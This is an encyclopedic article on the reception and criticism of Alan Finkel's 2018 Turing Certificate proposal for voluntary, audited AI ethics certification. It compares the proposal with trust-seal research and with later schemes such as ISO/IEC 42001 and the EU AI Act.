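# Reception and criticism of Alan Finkel's Turing Certificate

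## What Alan Finkel proposed

In May 2018, Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed the Turing Certificate, a voluntary scheme to certify developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their products, against agreed ethical standards. He chose the working title in honour of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 asked whether machines can think. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) reviewed seven AI certification programmes and plans from several countries and found that nobody had put Finkel's into effect.

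Finkel, an electrical engineer and neuroscientist, had founded Axon Instruments, a maker of electronic instruments, and had been chancellor of Monash University in Melbourne before he became Chief Scientist in January 2016. The Chief Scientist advises the federal government but cannot make rules, so Finkel could only argue for the certificate. He did so four times within a week in May 2018. His article for the World Economic Forum came out on 12 May. On 18 May he gave a radio interview in the morning and delivered the main speech at lunchtime in Sydney to the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy think tank. The news site The Conversation ran a shorter version the same day. The subject was topical because Google had just demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that telephones restaurants and hairdressers in a convincingly human voice, and the previous week's federal budget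 had set aside A$30 million for AI, part of it for a national AI ethics framework.

In Finkel's scheme, the Turing Stamp was the trustmark and the Turing Certificate was the certification. A trustmark is a label that shows buyers that a product or company has met a stated standard. A sound trustmark is backed by certification, which is a written finding by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets the standard. In self-certification, the company itself declares that it complies. Cihon and colleagues note the conflict of interest in this, though they add that audits and liability law can sometimes offset it.

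### The steps of the scheme

Finkel (2018) briefly described the scheme in the CEDA speech. A company would apply for certification, and independent auditors would examine its products, its business processes and its "ongoing compliance with clear and defined expectations". If the company met the standard, it could display the Turing Stamp, and consumers and governments could then favour it when buying.

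Two months later, in *What kind of society do we want to be?*, a speech to a human rights conference in Sydney, Finkel (2018) added that "a designated expert body" would write the standard in close consultation with consumer groups and industry. A company that wanted the mark would submit both the product and its own processes to an ethics audit. He thought Australia could pilot the idea and help it spread.

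Finkel added the audit fairly late. In *Human Intelligence 2.0*, Finkel (2017) suggested an earlier version at a Melbourne conference in November 2017. He called it "the Asimov", after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov and his laws of robotics. Companies and research laboratories could use the stamp if they agreed to certain ethical development standards, but he did not mention an auditor. By May 2018, outside inspection was the feature he defended most firmly.

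Finkel singled out government as a buyer. He told the CEDA audience that some agencies were already building AI into staff recruitment and others were exploring it for decisions and service delivery. These contracts would be worth a lot to suppliers, so a government that demanded a Turing Stamp would send "a powerful signal". Government News' *Government should lead AI certification* treated this as the main message of the day, and Computer Weekly's *Australia's chief scientist calls for AI regulations* said he was suggesting that government write the certificate into its procurement rules. Under such a rule, a company could still have traded lawfully without the stamp but could not have sold AI to the government, so a firm that depended on public contracts would have had little choice about getting certified.

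### Why a trustmark

Finkel argued that people trust strangers when they cross a road or eat in a café because laws, customs and penalties make strangers' behaviour predictable, and that AI had no comparable set of rules. He attributed public unease about AI to a lack of information and a lack of foreknowledge. He cited an estimate that only about 22,000 people in the world had doctorate-level training in AI, and many of them worked under commercial or security restrictions. Someone who uploaded photographs to Facebook had probably not expected the company to be able to identify tastes, personality type and even certain genetic disorders from them, and could not now undo the choice.

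Finkel argued that a government department might have the means to vet the supplier of an AI product, such as an algorithm, already on trial, to predict whether a particular child would be violent at school. An ordinary buyer has neither the time nor the knowledge to do this for every AI product, and rarely reads the terms and conditions. He also thought the industry's own efforts were insufficient. Google had an ethics board and Microsoft had published a 150-page book on human-friendly AI. He called these efforts positive "as far as they go", but asked who was defining or auditing the standards. He rejected a ban because it would discourage research in reputable institutions while other countries continued theirs. He also rejected a free-for-all, because the harm it caused would be the fastest route to a ban.

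Finkel modelled the buyer's side of his scheme on Fairtrade. A shopper who picks coffee with the Fairtrade logo need not understand labour law or commodity markets, because an independent auditor has verified that the farmers received a fair price and that no children or slaves did the work. The analogy works well for buyers but less well for auditors. A coffee auditor has fairly definite things to check, whereas in 2018 there was no agreed list of what an "ethical" AI developer must do, and Cihon and colleagues still found none three years later. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024), an international non-profit, also proposed a voluntary AI certification modelled on Fairtrade and led by civil society organisations.

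Finkel drew on his own career to describe the company's side. Axon Instruments had developed an electrical device for surgeons to implant in the human brain, and he had expected a long and tortuous struggle with ISO 9000, the quality management standards of the International Organization for Standardization. These standards cover how an organisation runs its processes rather than how a particular product performs. Finkel (2018) explained in the World Economic Forum article that ISO 9000 builds quality into each stage from conception through production to maintenance, and that internal and external audits enforce it. He came to see the standards as the framework for a competitive business, and Axon also applied them to its non-medical products because they gave it a commercial edge.

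From this he concluded that certification, "done right", should pay for itself because customers would pay a premium. He argued that start-ups would gain too, since it was "better to grow up with standards than bump into them in your teens". The Axon story only partly supports the claim. By Finkel's own account, regulators set the exacting standards for the implant, so the company had to meet them. It then voluntarily extended the system it had already built to the rest of its range. A software firm considering the Turing Certificate would face the whole expense at the outset, with no regulator requiring it and no certainty that customers would pay more.

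### Organisation and product, voluntary but external

Finkel wanted the certificate to cover the company as well as its product. He said manufacturing had long worked this way and that the case was stronger for software, because a washing machine will be the same in five years but an app "may well be radically different in five weeks". An assessment of the product alone would soon be out of date, and the customer would in practice be relying on the company that stores the data and writes the upgrades.

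In the radio interview, Kim Landers of ABC AM, a national current affairs programme, asked Finkel whether AI might simply outwit attempts to regulate it. He replied that this was why auditors had to examine the design process as well as the finished product, to make sure that appropriate behaviour was built in from the start. The management literature that Cihon and colleagues draw on supports him, since some attributes of a product, such as whether its makers followed ethical principles or tested it thoroughly, can be discovered only with inside information. Cihon and colleagues judged that certifying both developer and system "could be especially impactful", because it broadens the assessment and lets assessors use an established method, the organisational audit. They also recommended continuous assessment over a single check. Finkel's phrase "ongoing compliance" suggests the same approach,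 but he did not say how often the auditors would return, and even yearly visits would seem slow for his five-week app.

Finkel acknowledged that manufacturing standards are "both mandatory and enforceable". But he argued that AI development is "more elusive" than a factory, which is a visible operation in a known place, and that mandatory certification would therefore be "cumbersome". He gave a fuller argument in his 2017 speech, saying that medicines and cars take years to develop and leave a production line in finite numbers, while an algorithm costs almost nothing to copy, changes with a tweak to the code and can reach a mass audience almost at once. These are real obstacles for an inspector, and voluntary certification removes only some of them. Auditors no longer have to find the developers who come forward or struggle to gain access to them, but they still have to assess a product that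 keeps changing.

CEDA's *Trustmark needed to ensure ethical application of AI* reports that Finkel told the audience he had "to be very clear" that, although the scheme would be voluntary, outsiders would decide whether a company passed. He said good companies would welcome a process that weeded out poor behaviour, and consumers would insist on a stamp "with proven integrity".

Finkel told ABC AM listeners that they trust an electric kettle because of the CE mark on its base. He said the mark showed that the maker had met the ISO 9000 test, and that firms such as Germany's TÜV audited the whole process from concept to product. CE marking, the European system for showing that products meet legal requirements, does not generally work like that. As Cihon and colleagues point out, it requires outside verification for high-risk products and uses self-certification for low-risk ones. A CE mark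 may therefore rest only on the maker's own declaration, which Finkel had ruled out for the Turing Stamp.

### The stamp's place on the spectrum of rules

Finkel proposed the certificate as only one part of a wider system of AI regulation. He pictured the rules of human society as a spectrum, from manners and customs on the left, through codes of conduct within organisations, product standards and the regulation of medicine, finance and trade, then criminal law, to international prohibitions on chemical and biological weapons on the far right. The greater the capacity for harm, the more binding the rule. He thought AI needed a similar range, from consumer expectations for things like digital assistants to global agreements on autonomous weapons. The Turing Stamp belonged at the light-touch end, where Finkel saw "a worrying void" because nobody had written down what good behaviour meant in,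 for example, a social media company's use of AI. Medical devices, by contrast, would be subject to existing regulation.

The CEDA speech was less clear about how far to the right the stamp might reach. In 2017 Finkel had put self-driving cars in the middle of the spectrum, among things that need enforceable regulation, and he did not present them in the speech as candidates for the stamp. But he opened with questions about trusting AI to drive a taxi or pick out a target on a battlefield, and he closed with the image of himself stepping off the kerb in a few years into the path of a self-driving car. A listener could easily have concluded that the stamp was for such cars, and the Transport Workers Union apparently did. iTnews' *Chief Scientist's 'Turing stamp' for AI blasted* reported that the union's national secretary attacked the proposal, objecting to entrepreneurs making the rules for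 machines that decide who dies in a crash.

In July 2018, Finkel told the human rights conference that the voluntary system "would be suitable only for low-risk consumer technologies", such as smartphone apps and digital home assistants. Finkel (2020) repeated the sentence almost word for word on 18 August 2020 in *AI*, his last major speech on the subject as Chief Scientist. He again recommended the certificate and mentioned that he had discussed it with Standards Australia, the national standards body. The limit he stated in 2020 was therefore not a new concession to critics.

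Software that helps decide who gets a public service job does not fit the limit well, because it is not a consumer technology and few applicants would call it low-risk. Finkel had used government recruitment in May as his chief example of how public purchasing could reward holders of the stamp, but he did not return to it in July. For the public sector, he instead cited what Michael Pezzullo, the head of the Department of Home Affairs, called the "Golden Rule", under which no AI system should take away a person's right, privilege or entitlement unless the decision can be traced to an accountable human. That is a different kind of safeguard, and Finkel did not explain whether a government supplier would also need the stamp.

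### What he left open

Computer Weekly observed at the time that Finkel had not discussed what the certificate might test or how anyone would administer it. His other statements answer some of this, but they contain very little about the content of the standard. He wanted clear, defined expectations, and in July he said who should write them, but he listed no criteria. It is unclear whether a certified home assistant would have had to meet a given level of accuracy, store recordings for a limited time, or reveal that it was a machine. The Conversation article, in which Finkel (2018) restated the case for a general readership, gives no criteria either.

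Finkel also left the choice of auditors largely open. When Landers asked who would issue the mark, he said that there had to be an authority and that "it could be one of the existing authorities", and cited the testing companies that already audit manufacturers. He did not say who would confirm that a firm used to inspecting factories was competent to judge an algorithm or a company's handling of data.

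Finkel expected higher sales to cover applicants' costs, but he named no source of funds, public or private, for maintaining the standard, supervising auditors and hearing complaints. If certified companies paid for this work through their fees, the scheme would depend financially on the companies it was assessing. Cihon and colleagues saw this danger in a Danish data ethics label, where one organisation funded by certification fees was to set the criteria, review the applications and carry out the audits.

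Finkel was vaguest about what would happen to a certificate holder that broke the rules. In the World Economic Forum article he wrote that people face consequences when they fall short of society's standards and that AI developers should too, but the consequence he described was a way for consumers to "recognise and reward ethical conduct", which does not address a company that stops complying. Continuing audits imply that a company could lose its stamp, but he did not say who would withdraw it, whether the public would hear of it, or whether the company would owe anything to customers who had relied on the stamp when they bought. These details affect how well the scheme could have worked. Drawing on earlier research, Cihon and colleagues list serious consequences for failing an assessment among the features that encourage companies to change their practices and not merely collect the label.

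## Who supported the Turing Certificate and who objected

### The union and the Labor Party

The Transport Workers Union criticised the Turing Certificate in July 2018, two months after Finkel proposed it. The union's national secretary, Tony Sheldon, told iTnews that the idea was "miles off". He said voluntary certification would not protect citizens, and that the proposal did not account for machines being unable to predict human behaviour or make human ethical decisions.

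Technology Decisions' *AI dangerous if not properly regulated* (2018) gives a fuller account of the union's case, which mostly concerned driverless cars. Earlier that year, a car operated by Uber had killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Sheldon doubted that such cars would reduce road deaths, because their software could not allow for every situation, and he called the likely result "artificial stupidity". He also asked what would stop someone from hacking Uber's vehicles, since the company had lost the details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers and kept quiet about it for a year. The article contrasts this with Germany, where a 2017 law required a driver to sit behind the wheel of an autonomous vehicle, ready to take over.

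Some of these objections do not apply to Finkel's proposal. If machines cannot make ethical decisions, that is a reason to keep them away from certain decisions altogether, since neither a compulsory licence nor a voluntary stamp would improve their judgement. In complaining that profit-driven entrepreneurs would make up the rules, Sheldon overlooks the outside audit that Finkel had insisted on in May, although Finkel did not say until later in July that an expert body would write the standard. The objection to voluntary rules is much harder to answer. Unlike a law such as Germany's, which binds every manufacturer, a stamp binds only the companies that apply for it, and a company that hides a data breach for a year seems unlikely to volunteer for an audit.

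Finkel limited the certificate to low-risk consumer products, and he and the union agreed that driverless cars needed enforceable rules. But Sheldon had also complained that food delivery companies were getting away with exploitation because regulation had not caught up with their technology. A delivery app is a low-risk product for customers, but the same software may also determine how much work a rider gets, and auditors who looked only at the customer's side could miss that.

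iTnews reported that the federal Labor Opposition was "poised to reject" the stamp. This was the outlet's own reading, based on Sheldon's position in the party. His union had influential numbers at Labor's national conference, due that December, and he was in line for a Senate seat. The article quoted no Labor frontbencher and acknowledged that the party had no formal policy on AI regulation. It also connected the attack with a wider campaign over digital platforms: that week the union had begun a test case on whether a dismissed Foodora delivery rider was legally an employee.

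The union got a firmer result from the New South Wales Labor conference. It warned the conference of widespread job losses, and according to Technology Decisions the conference adopted Australia's first policy on the issue. That shows part of the party wanted AI regulated, but the conference was not voting on Finkel's certificate.

### Submissions to the Australian Human Rights Commission

The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, took submissions on human rights and technology in two rounds, on an issues paper in 2018 and then on a discussion paper from December 2019. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) names four first-round submitters who discussed the Turing Stamp: the consulting firm Deloitte, the University of Melbourne, the Castan Centre for Human Rights Law and an individual, E Fries. Finkel belonged to the expert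 group that reviewed and advised on the report.

Those who discussed the stamp did not necessarily endorse it. Deloitte is the most likely supporter, because Farthing and colleagues also list it among the organisations interested in trustmarks for ethical or rights-compliant AI, citing the same page of its submission for both points. The University of Melbourne later summarised its 2018 submission as promoting "Human Rights by default", which is compatible with a stamp but does not require one. The Commission's report does not record whether the Castan Centre or Fries supported or opposed the stamp.

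Other submitters gave views on AI certification in general. Google and the software company SAS were interested in trustmarks, though SAS also thought standards would do more good if they had legal force. The federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, supported certification as a way to tell people about a business's privacy credentials. The report does not list any of these three among those who discussed Finkel's idea. Computer Weekly's article on Finkel's speech quoted Kriti Sharma, who led work on AI at the software company Sage, as saying that developers must build ethics in from the start because an AI system is harder to fix later. That supports Finkel's reason for auditing the design process, but the article does not give her opinion of the certificate.

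Some small AI businesses came closer to Finkel's position without naming him. In *Australian Human Rights Commission AI* (2019), Braneshop, which teaches AI, announced a joint submission with the company Northraine and others to a related Commission consultation. Walter, Kemka and colleagues argued in *Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum Project Submission* that certification "need not be mandatory", and that a voluntary scheme would still show consumers that an algorithm had received basic scrutiny and give companies that adopted it a competitive edge.

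Walter and colleagues also gave an example of a test, which Finkel had not done. An assessor would try image recognition software on pictures representing all kinds of Australians equally, and judge how well it worked for people of every colour and appearance. They wanted a new public body to rate and approve AI systems, ideally with government money and no private funding from the companies it regulated. They weakened that safeguard by suggesting that the body might sell guidance on obtaining certification, since it would then earn fees from the firms it was about to judge.

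The Actuaries Institute was among the opponents of general AI certification. According to Farthing and colleagues, it wanted certification to be specific to each sector and proportionate to the risk of harm. Finkel's proposal partly addresses the concern about risk because it covers only low-risk AI, but it uses a single stamp for products as different as home assistants and smartphone apps.

The Digital Industry Group, a technology industry association, cautioned against any certification scheme. It argued that it would be hard to find enough expertise to govern one, and doubted that certification would help the public make better decisions. Finkel had unintentionally supported the first argument by pointing out how few people had doctorate-level training in AI. The auditors would have had to compete for those people with the companies they were inspecting.

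The Australia Institute's *Stronger Controls Around Artificial Intelligence Needed* summarises a submission in which the think tank's Centre for Responsible Technology called for formal regulation in place of voluntary ethical codes, and for an assessment of a technology's social impact before anyone could deploy it. The submission objected to voluntary codes in general. A certificate with an outside audit is stricter than a code that a company polices itself, but a company could refuse either one and still sell its product. The Commission supported voluntary certification in principle and recommended that a taskforce work out the details.

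### Stoljar on trusting machines and trusting people

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Daniel Stoljar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objected that Finkel's description of the problem confused two meanings of "AI". "Psychological AI" comes from the attempt to understand human capacities such as language and reasoning. If people have these capacities because of computational systems in the brain, then an artificial thing could in principle have the same systems and would really think. "Technological AI" is the attempt to build devices that duplicate or mimic things people do, such as driving a car or reading a medical scan. Such mimicry does not show that a machine thinks as people do, and Stoljar noted that machines often made mistakes no human would make.

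He held that the two kinds of AI raise different moral questions. In 2020 he considered psychological AI extremely remote, so the question of how to treat it was interesting but not urgent. He compared it to asking how people would live with Neanderthals if they had survived. Technological AI raised urgent questions, such as whether it would entrench existing inequalities, but in his view these were new forms of an old struggle over machines and the people who control them. He cited Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, in which a factory worker is strapped into a feeding machine.

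Stoljar applied this argument to Finkel's remark that people want rules that let them trust AI as they trust their fellow humans. He replied that if Finkel meant psychological AI, nobody yet needed such rules, and that if Finkel meant technological AI, "the proper object of trust" was the people who make and use the systems. Stoljar still thought something like the certificate "may be helpful" in dealing with technological AI.

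Finkel's design already met much of this objection, because his auditors would have examined the company as well as the product. It did less to cover the people who use AI. An employer might buy a certified recruitment tool and rely on it carelessly, and the scheme would not have required auditors to visit the employer. The argument does not depend heavily on Stoljar's 2020 estimate of how far off human-like AI was, because even a much more capable system would have a maker and an owner whose conduct an auditor could examine.

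Some evidence suggests that the wording matters. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 online participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge three scenarios involving AI in cars and answer questions about the technology. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of the scenarios, but it made them more willing to attribute benevolence to the technology. Although the experiment did not involve certification, it suggests that an official stamp promising "trustworthy AI" could encourage the confusion that worried Stoljar, and that a plainer description of what the auditors had checked would be safer.

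### Which companies would apply

A voluntary scheme may attract the worst companies instead of the good ones Finkel expected, a problem economists call adverse selection. A dishonest company gains more from a reassuring label than a company that customers already trust does, so if the label is easy to get, a disproportionate share of the companies that get it may be dishonest.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this among websites. He studied TRUSTe, an American organisation whose privacy seal appeared on sites including Microsoft's and eBay's. For roughly half a million of the most popular sites, as ranked by a large US internet provider, he compared TRUSTe's membership list with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in every web form it found and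 counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without the seal. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

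He used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to show when a seal is worth anything to a rational buyer. It should raise the buyer's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

that is, if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold the seal than untrustworthy ones. In his data about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites held the TRUSTe seal, against 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A shopper who knew these figures and nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

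Edelman blamed weak checking by TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and was paid by the companies it certified. It had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had also concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required an on-site audit or any change by a member. The membership seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, although Edelman had to assume that sites had behaved in the past as they did when he studied them.

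TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an earlier version of these findings, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. This shows that the process had some effect, but a site can improve and still be worse than the average site without a seal. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor was not testing compliance with TRUSTe's own rules, which allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman conceded the mismatch but argued that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. Users could have misunderstood the Turing Stamp in the same way, since "ethical" covers far more than an auditor could check.

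The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. In November 2014 it announced that TRUSTe, a seal provider, had agreed to pay US$200,000 to settle allegations against it. The agency alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out the annual rechecks it advertised in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013.

The most important difference between Finkel's plan and TRUSTe's was that outside auditors would have examined applicants. Edelman also studied a stricter competitor, the BBBOnLine privacy seal, and found that only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. This advantage over sites with no seal was not statistically significant, so BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem, but its members were not clearly better than average. Its caution also kept it small. It had issued 631 certificates, had a backlog of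 applications and eventually closed to new applicants. A rigorous Turing Certificate might well have followed the same course, especially if government contracts had suddenly required many suppliers to have one.

### Whether buyers would respond

Finkel's claim that certification would pay for itself depends on buyers preferring products with the stamp. Earlier research cited by Edelman offers some support, finding that online merchants with seals could charge higher prices without losing customers. This helps Finkel's case only if the audit is sound, because customers who favor a seal that is easy to get give dishonest companies an incentive to obtain it.

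Experiments on AI labels have produced conflicting results. Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) reported three studies in which a simple certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. A label that displayed the principles behind it increased both further. Seeing a labelled system also reduced people's trust in unlabelled ones and their intention to use them. Finkel wanted companies without the stamp to face this kind of market pressure once their competitors had it, but the pressure would also fall on honest companies that could not afford the audit.

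Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found much less. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and choosing how much of it to invest through an online bank's adviser. One group had an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second had the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, Finkel's example of an auditor. A third was told that the AI had been mathematically proven to work correctly, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

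| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences among the three AI groups in trust and money invested were small enough to be due to chance. The adviser's performance mattered more. When Tausch and colleagues later told participants that their investment had either grown by 10% a year or lost 3% a year, ratings of the adviser differed substantially.

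This result is discouraging for the Turing Stamp, since it concerns a familiar auditor and a decision about money. But the money was imaginary, and the researchers had told the TÜV group that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. This accurate warning may have weakened the label's effect, and few companies would print it beside a trustmark. Tausch and colleagues also mention a possible explanation from earlier research, that a label helps only when trust in a product is below a certain level. If so, the stamp would have been more useful to an unknown start-up than to Google.

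People expressed more support for labels than they showed when investing. Tausch and colleagues cite survey research in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification or professional designations very important when choosing a financial adviser. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many participants liked the idea of a central body producing AI labels, but some feared that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. A single stamp would avoid that problem but would leave out the detail that made labels more persuasive in the studies by Almeida and colleagues.

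Finkel's limit on his scheme may have weakened its commercial appeal by leaving it with lower-stakes products, for which buyers had the least reason to look for a stamp or pay extra for one. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) found that people preferred labels more strongly when the stakes were high, and that labels then had a greater effect on their trust and willingness to use AI. It also found that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about performance.

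## Auditing and enforcement compared with later AI assurance schemes

Three later schemes each do part of what Finkel wanted the Turing Certificate to do. In November 2019 the Australian government published eight AI ethics principles. In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require companies to show that "high-risk" AI systems meet legal requirements before selling them. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act are examples of AI assurance, which uses testing, auditing and certification to show whether an AI system or its maker meets stated requirements.

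| | Turing Certificate | AI Ethics Principles | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part? | Nobody; companies apply | Nobody | Nobody, though customers may insist on it | Anyone selling a high-risk system in the EU |
| What does the assessment cover? | The product, the developer's processes and continuing compliance | There is no assessment | How the organisation manages AI | The system, its documentation and the provider's quality management |
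| Who assesses? | Independent auditors | Nobody | An outside certification body | Often the provider itself; an outside body in some cases |
| What does a buyer see? | The Turing Stamp | No mark | A certificate for the organisation | CE marking on the system |
| What happens on failure? | No stamp; Finkel gave no procedure for withdrawing one | No penalty | The certifier can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate | Authorities can order changes, stop sales and impose fines |

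### Australia's AI Ethics Principles

The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) goes some way towards the list of requirements that Finkel's scheme lacked. Its eight principles cover the wellbeing of people, society and the environment, respect for human rights and autonomy, fairness, privacy and data security, safe and reliable operation, transparency, contestability and accountability. Contestability means that people have a timely way to challenge what a system does, and accountability means that identifiable people are responsible for the system at each stage of its life.

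Some AI ethics principles are easier to audit than others. The transparency principle says people should be able to find out when they are dealing with an AI system, and an auditor could check whether a telephone assistant like Google Duplex makes this possible. Fairness is harder to test because somebody has to decide which groups to compare and how big a difference counts as a failure. An auditor would have almost nothing to measure under the wellbeing principle, which says AI should benefit individuals, society and the environment.

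The government's principles are voluntary and come with no audit, certificate or mark. The closest provision to an audit is a recommendation, under accountability, for external review of systems that significantly affect a person's rights. It does not name a reviewer, and companies do not have to undergo a review. Finkel had proposed an audit but had not listed the requirements companies would need to meet.

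There is little evidence that organisations follow Australia's AI ethics principles. Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles* reports that National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI signed up to test them. This shows some interest from large companies, but not that they changed their products. For public agencies, the Australian Department of Finance has matched practical assurance measures to the eight principles, but advises that not every use of AI needs all of them. Finkel was careful to say in 2020 that the draft principles would reduce the risk of harm "if implemented". In October 2025 the government updated the principles with simpler guidance built around six practices.

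### ISO/IEC 42001 and the organisation behind the product

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls the AI it develops or uses. Among other things, the organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people, decide who will deal with them, keep records, check whether its controls work and correct what goes wrong. Like ISO 9000, the standard covers how an organisation is managed, so it is similar to the organisational half of Finkel's plan.

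Certification follows the general rules for management systems in ISO/IEC 17021-1. In a two-stage audit, auditors first read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready, then interview staff and examine records to see whether people follow the procedures. The organisation must deal with any serious failings before the certifier will issue a certificate, which lasts three years. During that time the certifier carries out smaller surveillance audits at least once a year, and it must fully reassess the organisation before renewing the certificate. If the organisation persistently or seriously falls short, the certifier suspends the certificate and may then withdraw it. Finkel's "ongoing compliance" would have needed similar rules.

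Finkel had also left open who would ensure that auditors were competent to judge AI. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) has since partly answered this by adding AI-specific requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies, such as JAS-ANZ in Australia and New Zealand, can use it to check the certifiers. IEC (2025) classes this certification as a third-party activity, so a company cannot issue its own certificate. The requirements were published in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certifiers worked without them. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, describes AI management certification as "a new certification market" that needs specific criteria for auditors' competence. Such criteria make it easier to reject unqualified auditors, but they do not increase the supply of qualified ones, whose shortage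 worried Finkel's industry critics.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation and does not show that any particular product is good. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a recruitment tool and no maximum difference between its treatment of men and women. The company must assess such risks and decide how to handle them, and the auditor checks that it has done so, usually by sampling its work. A company could follow its procedures and still release a poor product, or the auditor's sample could miss the product a buyer cares about. For this reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies from putting a management system certification mark on a product or its packaging in a way that suggests the product itself has passed.

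Finkel wanted the Turing Stamp to vouch for both the company and the product, which would have required two assessments. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services, and ISO says certifiers can build ISO/IEC 42006 into such schemes. A modern Turing Certificate could therefore combine the two assessments, but somebody would still have to write the product requirements.

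### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets set requirements. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because of its use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift.

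The area of use largely determines who carries out the assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, part of an online edition of the Act, providers of systems in seven of the eight areas assess themselves. In biometrics, a provider that has fully applied the official European standards may assess itself or use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. A provider must use a notified body if those standards do not exist or it has applied only part of them. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product, and adding AI does not by itself require an outside assessment.

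*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a provider that assesses itself to check its quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that its design and development process matches that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration and applies the CE marking. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas if self-assessment proves ineffective, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies.

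By affixing a CE mark, the provider declares that the system conforms to the Act, whether or not an outsider has checked it. The European Commission's *Article 48* allows a digital mark for software and requires the notified body's identification number to follow the mark if such a body took part. An informed buyer can therefore tell whether an outsider checked the system, but few buyers are likely to know that the number matters. Many could assume that there was an outside check, as Finkel did with his kettle.

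These rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for systems in the Annex III areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Finkel's scheme would have needed the same preparatory work, with much less money and no law to compel anyone to finish it.

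After those dates, a provider that breaks its obligations for a high-risk system will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Art. 99 AI Act*, a page on the penalties by the data protection firm DATUREX. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, and the Omnibus extended this concession to somewhat larger firms. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million a fine of up to €60,000.

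EU conformity assessment and the Turing Certificate would have covered largely different products. Finkel later limited his scheme to low-risk consumer products, most of which need no conformity assessment under the AI Act. For these products, the EU relies on lighter duties, such as telling people they are interacting with AI, and on voluntary codes of conduct. The EU system therefore does not make Finkel's idea redundant for the products he had in mind.

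### A tool that screens job applicants

Suppose a government agency buys a tool for recruitment, a use Finkel raised in the CEDA speech. The tool scores applications and gives recruiters a shortlist, which they can change.

Under Finkel's May 2018 plan, the agency could have required a Turing Stamp. Independent auditors would then have examined both the tool and its supplier, but nobody had written the standard they would have applied. Finkel's later limit on the scheme would probably have excluded the tool, so the agency would have needed another source of assurance.

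The AI Ethics Principles apply to such a tool. The supplier and the agency should avoid unfair discrimination, tell applicants about the AI, and let them challenge the outcome if it affects them significantly. A rejected applicant could reasonably cite the principles in a complaint, but could not enforce the principles themselves. The agency might make them legally binding on the supplier by writing them into its contract.

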